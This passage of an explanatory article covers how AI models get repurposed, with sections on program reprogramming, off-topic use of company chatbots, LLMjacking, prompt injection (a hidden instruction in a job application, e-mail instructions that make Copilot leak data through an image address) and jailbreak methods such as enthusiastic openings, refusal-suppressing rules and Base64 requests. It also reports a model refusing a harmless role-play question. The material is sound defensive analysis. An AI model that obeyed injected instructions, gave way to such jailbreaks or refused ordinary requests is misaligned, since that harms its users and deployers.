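If two examples have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, $r$ is 1 because each gradient involves a different pixel. If the gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, they cancel and $r$ is 0.

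When the researchers measured $r$ before fitting a program, it had no significant correlation with accuracy. The value of $r$ was highest, at about 92%, for the two networks repurposed from Chinese to Arabic digits, and both failed. Before fitting, the networks gave nearly all new-task pictures the same few labels, so the gradients were uninformative. When the researchers measured $r$ after fitting, its correlation with accuracy was 0.98. Englert and Lazić object that this correlation is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. Their objection is strong, because anyone who has fitted a program can measure its accuracy directly.

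Frame size also mattered. Reducing the frame's width and height from 224 to 64 pixels cut EfficientNet's accuracy on MNIST from 90.6% to 70.6%, although Zheng and colleagues call the role of frame size marginal compared with that of the gradients.

### Nearest references in random networks

SnatchML, which classifies an input by finding the most similar stored output, also works on random networks. The table compares the accuracy Ghorbel and colleagues reported for a random network and two trained ones. Each cell gives accuracy from features, then from logits.

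| New task | Random guessing | Random 2D-CNN | ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 17% | 48% / 42% | 56% / 60% | 48% / 48% |
| Identity, people from the emotion collection | 1% | 67% / 47% | 65% / 63% | 65% / 45% |
| MNIST digits | 10% | 80% / 30% | 93% / 91% | 91% / 62% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 kinds of object | 1% | 5% / 2% | 23% / 20% | 13% / 6% |

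In the paper's table of results for the random network, the caption describes the network as randomly initialised, but the column headings list it as trained on the emotion collection. The caption is probably right, because a network trained to recognise those emotions should score far above 48%.

If so, the random network identified people about twice as accurately as the same design trained on emotions, which reached 33% accuracy from features. Training on emotions may have removed information about identity, or the two tests may have used different pictures. Either way, the result casts some doubt on the idea that emotion recognisers reveal identity because they have learned about faces. Training made a clear difference for CIFAR-100, where the network trained on ImageNet was more than four times as accurate as the random one, though the two networks also differ in design.

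Ghorbel and colleagues explain the results for unrelated tasks by comparing the network to a random projection, which multiplies the input by a grid of random numbers to produce a shorter list. According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a suitable projection $f$ nearly preserves the distance between every two points in a set:

$$(1-\epsilon)\|u-v\|^2 \le \|f(u)-f(v)\|^2 \le (1+\epsilon)\|u-v\|^2$$

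$\epsilon$ is the permitted error. The length of the new list needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of points, divided by $\epsilon^2$. If two pictures of the same digit are close together before the projection, they are likely to be close together afterwards. A very short list preserves distances less well, which may be why the random network's accuracy on digits fell from 80% with features to 30% with logits.

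The lemma applies to linear projections, and Ghorbel and colleagues accept that it cannot rigorously explain a nonlinear network. They also cite a proof by Giryes and others that random networks preserve much of the data's structure and tend to shrink distances more between inputs separated by small angles than between those separated by large ones. If inputs of the same class are separated by small angles, this could make classification somewhat easier.

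However, the random-projection explanation weakens the claim that SnatchML hijacks the model. If a random network mostly preserves the distances between pictures, an attacker could measure those distances directly on the pictures, without the network. Ghorbel and colleagues do not test raw pixels, so the model's contribution is unknown. The random network would have contributed a great deal to the MNIST result if raw pixels gave 40%, but nothing if they gave 80%.

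The comparison matters particularly for identifying people from the emotion collection. Its pictures come from short video clips, so pictures of the same person may share lighting, hair and clothing. Matching raw pixels might then work well without a model that has learned about faces.

The outputs could still be harmful even if this comparison gave a poor result. A server that receives only feature vectors has no pixels to match, but vectors that preserve distances can still reveal who is in the picture.

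### What a prompt can and cannot change

The same question applies to language models, since a prompt might draw on learned skills or might itself contain most of the solution. Part of the answer depends on attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. For each token, an attention layer scores every token available to it, converts the scores into weights with the softmax, and takes a weighted average of the information from those tokens.

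Suppose one layer of a model gives a text's two tokens attention scores of 2 and 1. They receive 73% and 27% of the attention. If a learned prefix with a score of 3 is added before the text, it takes about 67%, leaving 24% and 9% for the two tokens. The first token still gets $e^{2-1} \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as the second. In that layer, the prefix can add information and reduce the text's influence, but it cannot change how much attention the text's tokens receive relative to one another. The prefix also changes the inputs to later layers, so the text's scores there can change. The restriction therefore holds only within one layer and does not rule out a prefix making a deep model perform a new task.

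An ordinary user can add only real tokens, which *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a hard prompt. The paper derives one limit of hard prompts by counting. With a vocabulary of $T$ tokens, there are $T^n$ prompts of $n$ tokens but $T^m$ possible answers of $m$ tokens. If answers are much longer than prompts, there are too few prompts to produce every answer reliably. Most of the missing answers would be gibberish, so this limit alone rarely matters to a user. But it means a short prompt can only select from what the model's weights make available.

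Very long prompts have the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a given model, a sufficiently long prompt leads to almost the same answer for any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. With equal attention scores, a question of 10 tokens after a prompt of 990 would receive only 1% of the attention. A trained model can delay this effect by giving the question higher scores. If each question token scored 5 points more than each prompt token, the question would receive about 60%. A user therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether a prompt of practical length is too long.

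Other theorems show that prompts can be much more powerful when the model's weights are chosen for the purpose. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Qiu and others that a suitable transformer, the usual design for language models, can compute anything a computer program can if it receives the right prompt. Qiu's transformer is like a computer built to run programs, with the prompt as the program. Yu and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Petrov and others, in which prompts let specially designed transformers approximate any function of certain kinds. These results are compatible with the limits above because a user of a deployed model has to work with whatever weights its training produced.

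Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, link what a prompt can do to how the model was trained. They treat a trained network as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which kind of training sequence it is processing. For example, if an ideal predictor has been trained only on coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time, a long run of heads would make it predict heads with a probability close to 80%. No prompt could raise the prediction to 95%, because the prediction is always a weighted average of 20% and 80%. Reaching 95% would require changing the weights.

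Large language models are trained on far more varied material, so this limit is much harder to find. Real models are also only approximately ideal predictors. The theory still gives a reason to expect that a prompt works best when the new task resembles something in the training data, which contrasts with the results on scrambled digits. An image program can set hundreds of thousands of pixel values freely, while a written prompt has to use tokens in the model's vocabulary.

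Learned prefixes fall between the two. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) found that learning values only for the embedding layer worked much worse than learning a full prefix. They rank written prompts below both in expressive power. A more expressive prefix can bring out more of a model's abilities, but it can also learn more of the task itself.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) used learned prefixes to find out what information GPT-2, an early language model, contains. Prefixes fitted to a version of GPT-2 with random weights did barely better than always giving the most common answer. They could evidently learn which answer was most common, but could do little more without the trained model. Prefixes fitted to the trained model did as well as or better than small classifiers that read its feature vectors.

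### Testing whether the model performs the new task

The experiments above suggest two measurements, one for the model's contribution and one for the contribution of its training. If $A$ is accuracy on new inputs, with both maps fixed in advance, then

$$\text{model's contribution} = A(\text{maps with model}) - A(\text{maps alone})$$

$$\text{training's contribution} = A(\text{trained model}) - A(\text{random model})$$

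It is reasonable to say that a model performs a new task if the first difference is clearly above zero, and that it does so because of what it has learned only if the second difference is also clearly above zero. The random model needs the same design as the trained model, sensibly scaled weights and an equally careful search for a program. Otherwise, its failure may reflect badly scaled weights.

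"Maps alone" means the best result that the same input map, output map and stored examples can give without the model. For SnatchML, this is the result of applying the nearest-reference rule to raw inputs. For the translation rule used to reprogram text classifiers, the one-layer network's result is a rough substitute for this baseline.

| Case | Maps alone | Random model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
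| MNIST digits, program added to the input | about 10% | up to 93% | 95–98% |
| MNIST digits, SnatchML with features | not reported | 80% | 58–93% |

In the first case, the model's computation at the time of use accounts for nearly all of the result, and training adds a modest amount. In the second, the published results are not enough to calculate the model's contribution. The trained models also differ in design from the random one, so the second row does not isolate the effect of training.

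Prompts need particular care because they can contain answers. Yu and colleagues prove that accuracy on a set of examples reliably carries over to new ones if the set is large enough for the length of the prompt. For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula requires about 890,000 examples to keep the difference between the two accuracies below ten percentage points with 95% confidence. It requires so many because it covers every possible prompt of that length, including one chosen to fit the examples. A tester who fixes the prompt first and then uses fresh questions needs far fewer.

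If a user asks the ticket assistant for a poem about the sea, the request contains almost none of the poem, and a random model would return gibberish. The assistant's poem therefore differs greatly from both the request and the random model's output. If the user instead pastes in a finished poem and asks the assistant to repeat it, the input map has already supplied the answer, and the model contributes nothing.

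## Making a language-model application do other work

The ticket assistant can write a poem because its deployer built it on a model that could already write poems. For an ordinary booking website, programmers write a separate function for each task, such as finding a train or taking a payment, so the site cannot produce a poem unless someone writes a function for it.

### Restricting a general model

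A company that builds an application on a language model adds few abilities of its own. Its main job is to keep the model on one subject, such as train tickets. *Beyond Jailbreak* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a change in the developer's role from implementing capabilities to restricting them.

Developers often use instructions in the system prompt to keep an application to its intended subject. The model receives these instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, and its training determines which it follows when they conflict. Unless the developer adds a separate check, no software blocks a request for Python code. The boundary is also hard to put into words. A customer of an electronics shop might reasonably want a few lines of code to test a device they bought, so an instruction to discuss only the shop's products doesn't clearly rule code out.

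Tools can widen the range of possible tasks further. OpenAI's platform for custom chatbots, GPTs, gives each new application web search and an image generator by default. On AgentBuilder, a similar platform from the Chinese company Baidu, Zhang and colleagues found 258 applications with a map tool. They judged that 117 of these did not need it, including one that offered divorce counselling.

### Capability space

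Zhang and colleagues call the tasks that a developer selects from the model's full range the application's capability space. If $M$ is the underlying model, $C$ the developer's constraints and $T$ the set of chosen tasks, an ideal application satisfies

$$P_M((a,t) \mid C) > 0 \ \text{ for } t \in T, \qquad P_M((a,t) \mid C) \to 0 \ \text{ for } t \notin T$$

Here $P_M((a,t) \mid C)$ is the probability that the application completes task $t$ when a user enters $a$. The second condition must hold for every possible input, including those an attacker designs. Almost no real application could meet it exactly, because the softmax gives every token a probability above 0.

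An application can fail in three ways. One is a capability downgrade, in which an input makes it do its own job badly. The researchers' example is an auditing assistant at a cryptocurrency company that approves a theft because the thief worded the transaction cleverly. Fast Company describes a case from late 2023 in which a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything they said, and it agreed to sell a $76,000 Chevrolet for one dollar. This was also a capability downgrade, because the chatbot was still selling cars and had not been given a new task.

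A capability upgrade is repurposing in the ordinary sense. Someone makes one application do another's work, for example by getting the auditing assistant to write marketing copy. Zhang and colleagues cite the social network Rednote, which quickly added a translation feature in early 2025 for Americans arriving from TikTok. Users found they could make the translator do unrelated tasks.

In a capability jailbreak, the user gets past both the developer's limits and the model's safety refusals, and can then make the application do anything. The first two failures don't require getting past the model's safety training, because no model is trained to refuse to translate a letter or write a sorting function.

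### A test of popular applications

Zhang and colleagues collected descriptions and other metadata for 807,207 applications on four platforms: GPTs, AgentBuilder, ByteDance's Coze, and Poe, which offers models from many companies. The researchers could read system prompts only on AgentBuilder. Of 11,176 prompts there, 43.41% contained no limits on what the application should do.

The true share of applications without a useful limit may be higher, because the language model that counted the limits in each prompt did so generously. In the paper's own example, a prompt for a cruise-ticket assistant, the one "limitation" is an instruction to tell customers politely when a ticket has sold out and suggest an alternative. That instruction would not stop anyone from asking the assistant for something unrelated, such as a poem. The percentage also weights little-used and popular applications equally,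 and comes from a single platform.

For the practical tests, the researchers chose the 50 most popular applications on each platform, and 199 of these were still available. They sorted the applications into 20 categories, such as law, shopping and weather, and gave each one tasks from categories other than its own. Some tasks came from the sample questions that applications show their users, and GPT-4o generated others. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer completed the task, and human volunteers agreed with 283 of the 300 judgements they checked.

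| Platform | Applications tested | Did tasks from 15 or more categories | Did a malicious task when asked directly | Did a malicious task, rewording allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs | 50 | 49 | 0 | 46 |
| Coze | 50 | 35 | 13 | 47 |
| AgentBuilder | 49 | 33 | 0 | 47 |
| Poe | 50 | 27 | 4 | 38 |
| Total | 199 | 144 | 17 | 178 |

(The paper's text swaps the figures of 33 and 27 for AgentBuilder and Poe.)

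The paper's main result is that 178 applications, or 89.45%, were open to abuse. The abstract describes these as applications that could perform tasks from more than 15 categories or malicious ones, but the table shows that the 178 are only those that completed at least one malicious task. On GPTs, 49 applications passed the category test and 46 performed a malicious task, so at least three passed the category test without performing a malicious task. Counting applications that met either criterion would give at least 181.

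That makes 178 a poor measure of repurposing, because resistance to malicious requests comes largely from the underlying model's safety training. On GPTs, where every application used the same model, 60% of the applications complied with only one of the researchers' attack prompts, the same one in each case. The test was also easy to fail. The researchers tried five kinds of adversarial rewording and repeated refused requests three times. If an application refused 90% of the time and each attempt was independent, it would still have about a 79% chance of complying at least once in 15 attempts.

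The 144 applications (72%) that worked across 15 of the 20 categories are better evidence of repurposing. This standard is demanding, so an application that writes code but does nothing else outside its field would count as safe. However, the paper does not specify how many tasks in a category an application had to complete. It also assigned each application a single category, though some developers may have wanted a general study helper or companion, in which case they would not mind it answering questions about books, law and the weather. A stricter test would compare each application's answers with what its developer wanted to allow.

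Seventeen applications performed malicious tasks without rewording. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some developers had accidentally disabled the model's refusals through their own instructions. The researchers tested this on applications they had built themselves and found that an instruction never to refuse a user could have that effect. A developer might add such a line to stop a support assistant from turning away customers.

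### What better prompts achieved

To test whether clearer instructions help, Zhang and colleagues took a prompt with no restrictions and wrote a second version with explicit limits, modelled on a well-designed prompt from another application. They built an application from each version on every platform and repeated this five times. With the clearer prompts, the applications performed between 5.3% and 80% fewer out-of-scope tasks.

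In the best case, the number of kinds of out-of-scope task that an AgentBuilder application performed fell from 15 of 21 to three. A 5.3% reduction means one fewer task out of 19. The same limits had much less effect on Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model available through Poe, than on Baidu's model, so a developer who changes models cannot assume that a tested prompt will keep working.

These figures mostly show how an application handles a user who simply asks for something else. A user determined to get code can rephrase the request many times, and the researchers say such users can easily get past a topic check that relies on the model itself.

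Some applications were hard to repurpose because their design left little room for other tasks. One was an intelligence test that asked every user the same ten questions. Another produced a picture whatever the user wrote. A third answered only questions that mentioned self-driving tours, although a user who knew this could bypass the restriction by mentioning them. Altogether, 27 applications failed to answer general questions such as how many seasons there are in a year, and these rarely performed tasks from other categories either. Their developers had made them more like ordinary software, which accepts only certain inputs and produces only certain outputs. That would suit a ticket assistant better than a shopping assistant, whose customers ask unpredictable questions about thousands of products.

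### Free coding help from company chatbots

In spring 2026, people on social media began to share screenshots of company chatbots writing code. The examples from Amazon's assistant showed it writing a program for the Fibonacci numbers, a standard exercise for beginners, and giving a full recipe for spaghetti bolognese. The evidence is strongest for Amazon because CIO.com, a news site for IT managers, repeated the experiment for *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026).

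Fast Company reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users got around the restrictions on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. It cites Lasso Security, which found that Rufus would answer almost any question. Reddit users claimed to have identified the underlying model as Anthropic's Claude and to have got past a simple keyword filter, but their posts are weaker evidence than a test by a named company or news site.

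The evidence is less clear for Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle. In March, posts appeared to show Pepper solving programming problems. A Chipotle spokesperson told CIO.com that the viral post was "Photoshopped", and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. But Wright reported in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026) that in June a developer named Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with Chipotle's servers and published software that sent Pepper requests directly. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, built that connection into an open-source coding tool and called the result ChipotlAI Max.

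Wright also reports that Chipotle then changed its service so that the connection no longer worked. Published code is better evidence than a screenshot because other people can run it, and a company would have little reason to block a chatbot that could not write code. Pepper dates from 2020 and runs on Amelia, a conversation system from IPsoft. A scripted ordering system of that age could not write new Python programs, so if ChipotlAI Max worked as described, someone must have added a generative model to Pepper since then. Chipotle's denial is therefore probably wrong about Pepper's abilities, even if the image it was asked about was fake.

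Posts claimed that McDonald's support assistant would debug Python code, but there is hardly any evidence for this. Fast Company found that the posts all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source familiar with the matter said that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit, and that the screenshots and videos were believed to be fraudulent. The source may have had an interest in protecting McDonald's, but nobody appears to have produced a test that others could repeat.

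Whether such use is illegal depends partly on how people do it. Joseph DeMarco, a lawyer whom Wright interviewed, compared it with taking too many free samples in a supermarket. He didn't consider it hacking in the usual sense, because Pepper was open to the public and nobody guessed a password. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor, thought Dezendorf had taken a larger risk by publishing a guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots, since the guide could help establish intent.

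### What free use costs

Language-model providers usually charge by the token. Nik Kale, a security specialist quoted in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, estimates that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a simple coding request over 2,000. If five of every 100 sessions are coding requests that use 2,000 tokens each, and the other 95 use 250 each, the coding requests account for 10,000 of 33,750 tokens, or about 30%. This is consistent with analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's estimate that 5% to 8% of a chatbot's traffic could consume a quarter or more of its computing budget.

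The cost may still be small. At an assumed price of ten dollars per million tokens, a 2,000-token answer costs two cents, and 50,000 of them cost 1,000 dollars. Kale's comparison may also exaggerate the difference in cost, because the company pays to process the system prompt and any product information with every request, and that cost is about the same for both kinds of question.

Other specialists in the same article doubt that companies need to worry much. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner points out that most large organisations pay a flat rate or run their own models. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group asks why anyone would struggle with a shop's chatbot when they could use ChatGPT for free. Kale replies that free accounts have strict limits, while many company chatbots have none. A follow-up article, *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), suggests that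 companies might do best to ignore the freeloaders and focus on serving customers.

St-Maurice's objection applies to one person with one question, but not to someone who resells access. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into services that sell access to leading models at about a tenth of the normal price. Resellers get their tokens from free trial accounts, stolen payment cards and, in some cases, badly built support chatbots. Each source may yield little before its owner blocks it, but software can exploit many at once.

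A small company can lose a lot of money this way. Claire Vo runs ChatPRD, an AI service for product managers, on her own. She wrote in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (2026) that fraud cost her tens of thousands of dollars in a year. People repeatedly signed up for free trials, resold promotional codes and connected her product to relays that passed on other people's requests. Some of the work she paid for went into maps for the games Roblox and Fortnite. She eventually ended free trials. The figures are her own, but they describe actual losses, whereas Kale and Gogia were estimating.

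Companies can reduce the cost in several ways, each with a drawback. A limit on the length of answers may cut off a legitimate customer with a complicated problem, and a freeloader can get around it by splitting a task into smaller parts. Using a second model to check each question adds cost and may delay the reply. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester recommends small models that cover only one subject, which are much less useful to a freeloader, but she says hosting one privately is the most expensive option.

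### Stolen access to a model

Attackers can bypass the company's chatbot and take over the company's access to the model. In LLMjacking, they use a stolen key (a code that identifies a paying customer's software to the provider) or find a model server that its owner left open to the internet. *Token bleed*, an article by the consultancy Thoughtworks, credits the security company Sysdig with the term and repeats an estimate by unnamed researchers that one campaign can cost a victim about $100,000 a day. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 calls the practice token jacking and treats it as a new form of an old crime, stealing access to computing resources.

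In October 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described a decoy that the security company Symantec had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. That summer, the operators of an attack tool sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out. The operators wanted the model to look for vulnerable computers, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval. They also included a jailbreak in case the model refused.

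Besides free computing, the operators of such a tool gain anonymity, because their requests appear to come from the victim, and the provider cannot punish them by closing their own account. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses during the monitoring period. Most came from people looking for open models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. Symantec did not run the attackers' instructions, so the case shows what they intended to do but not how well it would have worked.

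Like other theft of access, LLMjacking does not have to change the model's task. It is also simpler to remedy than misuse of a chatbot, because the owner of a stolen key can cancel it and the owner of an open server can require a password. A shop's support chatbot has to answer strangers, so the shop cannot restrict access in the same way.

### Instructions from a third party

In the chatbot cases, the person who typed the request wanted the result, whereas in prompt injection the instructions come from somebody else. This difference matters for protecting users, because a third party's instructions can make an assistant act against its user's interests. Fast Company also uses "prompt injection" for a customer's own messages.

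Zhang and colleagues tested a simple version on Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They asked it to assess a job candidate whose application contained a hidden instruction to give a glowing recommendation. The model gave one, which shows how an applicant could determine the output of a model run by the employer. This example was one of 2,790 test pairs that the researchers tried on six freely available models. Each pair consisted of an ordinary text and a version with misleading content added. The additions led to wrong answers in 24% of the pairs for the most resistant model and 36% for the least resistant. The researchers ran the models without the additional defences that a recruitment company might use.

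A dishonest recommendation is a capability downgrade, since the model still appears to be assessing candidates. The attacker can do more if the assistant has access to private information. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's e-mails and documents. An outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions for the model. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that e-mail together with confidential material. The instructions would then make Copilot put some of the material into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would request the image automatically, sending the information to the outsider. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

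The employee had asked an ordinary question, and Copilot had permission to read every document it used. This is called a confused-deputy problem, in which a trusted program uses its authority on behalf of somebody who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose which file received the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission.

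Hardy's solution was to attach the permission to the request. Instead of a file's name, the user would give the compiler a credential granting access to the file, and nobody could pass on authority they did not have. This is harder to arrange with a language model because the employee's question and the outsider's e-mail reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish which words carry the employee's authority.

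### Permissions for a single task

One proposal applies Hardy's reasoning in the software around the model. This software grants an agent (a model that can use tools) only the permissions needed for the current task and withdraws them afterwards, rather than giving it permanent access to everything its user can reach. If an employee asks for a summary of today's e-mails, the agent can read those e-mails and nothing else. If one of them contains an instruction to forward an invoice, the model may still try to follow it, but the mail system will block the attempt because the agent has no permission to send anything. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

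The software has to set the agent's permissions before the model reads any text from outsiders. If the agent could request more access during a task, a planted instruction could make it do so. But the software can't always tell from an employee's request which permissions the task will need. If the employee writes "deal with whatever Anna needs", the task depends on the contents of Anna's e-mail. The software could ask the employee to approve each additional step, but people who receive many such questions tend to approve them without reading carefully.

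Permissions also need to cover less obvious channels. In the Copilot attack, displaying an image was enough to get the information out, so the assistant never had to send an e-mail. A task may also require a risky combination of permissions. To answer a supplier's question about an order, an agent has to read the supplier's e-mail, look up the order and send a reply. The software can limit what a malicious supplier could obtain by restricting the reply to that supplier and the search to that order, but it cannot prevent the supplier from influencing the wording of the reply.

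Narrow permissions do not prevent the poem or the free Python code, because the assistant needs no tools to write either and must be able to return text to do its job. A deployer who wants to prevent such answers has to restrict the text itself.

### A guarantee against off-topic answers

Zhang and colleagues' ideal application would have zero probability of performing tasks outside its purpose. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim for a proven upper limit on the probability of an unwanted answer, which is more achievable. Their example is a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds meaningless characters to the request. Ordinary defences can only be tested against known tricks of this kind, but a proof would also cover undiscovered ones.

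Let $L(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a system gives the exact answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The system has a domain certificate with limit $\epsilon$ if

$$L(y \mid x) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every } y \in F$$

where $F$ is the set of forbidden answers. It contains off-topic answers that could be useful or harmful, and leaves out harmless gibberish.

To achieve this, Emde and colleagues add a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which they train only on texts about the permitted subject. The main model proposes an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens. The system then compares the probability that each model gives the answer, and accepts it only if

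$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability and $k$ is a limit that the deployer chooses. If the answer fails, the main model tries again, up to $T$ times in total, after which the system declines to answer. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so no wording of the prompt can influence its probabilities.

The limit grows with $N$ because small differences between the models accumulate over a long answer. The following example uses the researchers' illustrative probabilities for each token, with $k = 2$ and answers of 20 tokens. With this $k$, the main model's probability per token can be at most four times the guide's, on average.

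| | On-topic answer | Off-topic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main model, per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide, per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Ratio, per token | 2 | 10 |
| Result | accepted | rejected |
| Upper limit on the answer's probability, one try | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-28}$ |

The last row comes from the theorem that Emde and colleagues prove. For the complete system $M$ and every prompt $x$,

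$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

The system can return $y$ only if the main model proposes it and the check accepts it. If the check accepts it, the main model's probability of proposing it was at most $2^{kN} G(y)$, and the main model has at most $T$ chances to propose it. An attacker could find a prompt that raises the probability of the off-topic answer to, say, 0.9 per token, but the ratio would then rise to 90 and the check would reject the answer. To pass the check, the attacker would have to keep the main model's average at or below 0.04 per token, and a 20-token answer would then almost never appear.

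The researchers tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions, and report tight limits with minimal effect on how often the system refuses. For Shakespeare, the guide had 33.7 million parameters and the main model about two billion, so running the guide adds little computation. Repeated attempts by the main model add much more. If a freeloader asks for a 2,000-token program and the system allows five tries, the deployer may pay for 10,000 tokens before the system declines, five times as many as if the assistant had written the code.

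The deployer also has to choose $k$. A lower value gives a stronger guarantee but rejects more legitimate answers, particularly ones that depend on details in the user's question. Suppose a patient asks about a rare medicine by name. The main model will probably repeat the name because it has just processed it, but the guide hasn't processed it and may assign it a very low probability.

The certificate doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will stay on topic, because it limits the probability of each forbidden answer separately. A short program can have an enormous number of versions with different variable names and comments, and each version counts as a separate answer. Adding up the limits for all forbidden answers of one length seldom gives a useful result. For answers of 100 tokens with $k = 2$, the guide's total probability of producing any forbidden answer would have to be below about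 $10^{-60}$ for the combined limit to fall below 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate the full sum or even describe the forbidden set precisely, and they check the certificate on a finite collection of off-topic answers.

This affects their advice to deployers. They suggest that a service with ten requests per second could tolerate one answer from such a collection per year, which would require an $\epsilon$ of about $10^{-9}$. Ten requests per second is about 315 million a year, so that limit is low enough for one particular answer. But if the collection has 1,000 answers, each at the limit, an attacker who sent every request could expect about 315 of them a year. The measured probabilities may be far below the limit, but the deployer would have to add them up to know whether the total is tolerable.

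The guide also scores only the wording of an answer, so the certificate does not rule out bad medical advice from the health chatbot, or a new task whose answers look like medical advice. A user could ask the chatbot to reply "drink more water" if a film review is positive and "get more sleep" if it is negative. The guide would rate both replies as quite likely, just as "ostrich" was an ordinary answer from the classifier that counted squares.

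## Jailbreaks and tasks the model was trained to refuse

In addition to the limits a deployer sets for a single application, the developer of the underlying model trains it to refuse certain requests in every application. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, describe it as replacing a request $P$ that the model would refuse with a modified request $P'$, in the hope of getting an answer to $P$. The attacker wants the model to use its abilities properly, whereas an adversarial example is meant to make it err.

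### Scope and safety rules

A request can break the deployer's limits, the developer's safety rules, both or neither. The ticket assistant could receive any of these requests:

| Request | Outside the deployer's subject? | Against the developer's safety rules? |
|---|---|---|
| When does the last train leave? | No | No |
| Write a poem about the sea. | Yes | No |
| Make my expired ticket look valid. | No | Yes |
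| What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign? | Yes | Yes |

Wei and colleagues use the stop-sign question as a mild example. The expired-ticket request is about train tickets, so a topic check might let it through even though the railway would probably disapprove. Only the last two requests require a jailbreak. The poem just has to get past the system prompt.

A jailbreak is also repurposing if it makes the model perform an unintended task with an ability it already has. Getting a model to answer the stop-sign question qualifies, because the model learned about saws and metal posts from ordinary text. Tricking a translation service into translating a threat it would normally refuse is a jailbreak but not repurposing, because the service is still doing its original task.

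### Conflicting aims and gaps in safety training

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The later training changes which requests the model answers, but doesn't necessarily remove the information it learned earlier. Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons refusal can fail.

The first kind of failure is called competing objectives. The model has learned to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and some inputs make these aims conflict. For example, an attacker might make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its answer enthusiastically. The instruction about the opening is harmless by itself, so the model tends to follow it. In ordinary text, a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic opening, so the model then tends to answer the request.

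The second is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers many more kinds of text than its safety training. GPT-4 had learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. Its safety training probably included no requests in Base64, so it had never learned to refuse them.

To test these ideas, the researchers tried 30 methods, including an unchanged request as a control, on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They labelled the replies by hand. The table gives the share of requests each model answered.

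| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Enthusiastic opening | 22% | 0% |
| Neutral opening, for comparison | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against typical refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed, for comparison | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Best combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

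With 32 requests, each counts for about three percentage points, so the evidence that the enthusiastic opening matters is only seven successes against two, on one model. The rules about wording are better evidence for competing objectives, because they worked on eight requests with GPT-4 and five with Claude, and their reversed versions never worked. In a larger set of 317, at least one of the three strongest methods succeeded on 96% of requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

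GPT-4 was vulnerable to requests written in Base64 because it could read them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not solve the problem by itself, and that a safety mechanism needs to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects.

Claude v1.3 resisted every attack that relied mainly on role play, and there are signs that Anthropic had trained it to do so. However, it also refused a harmless question asked in the same format, so it had apparently learned to avoid role play more than to recognise harm. Attacks that used other methods still worked.

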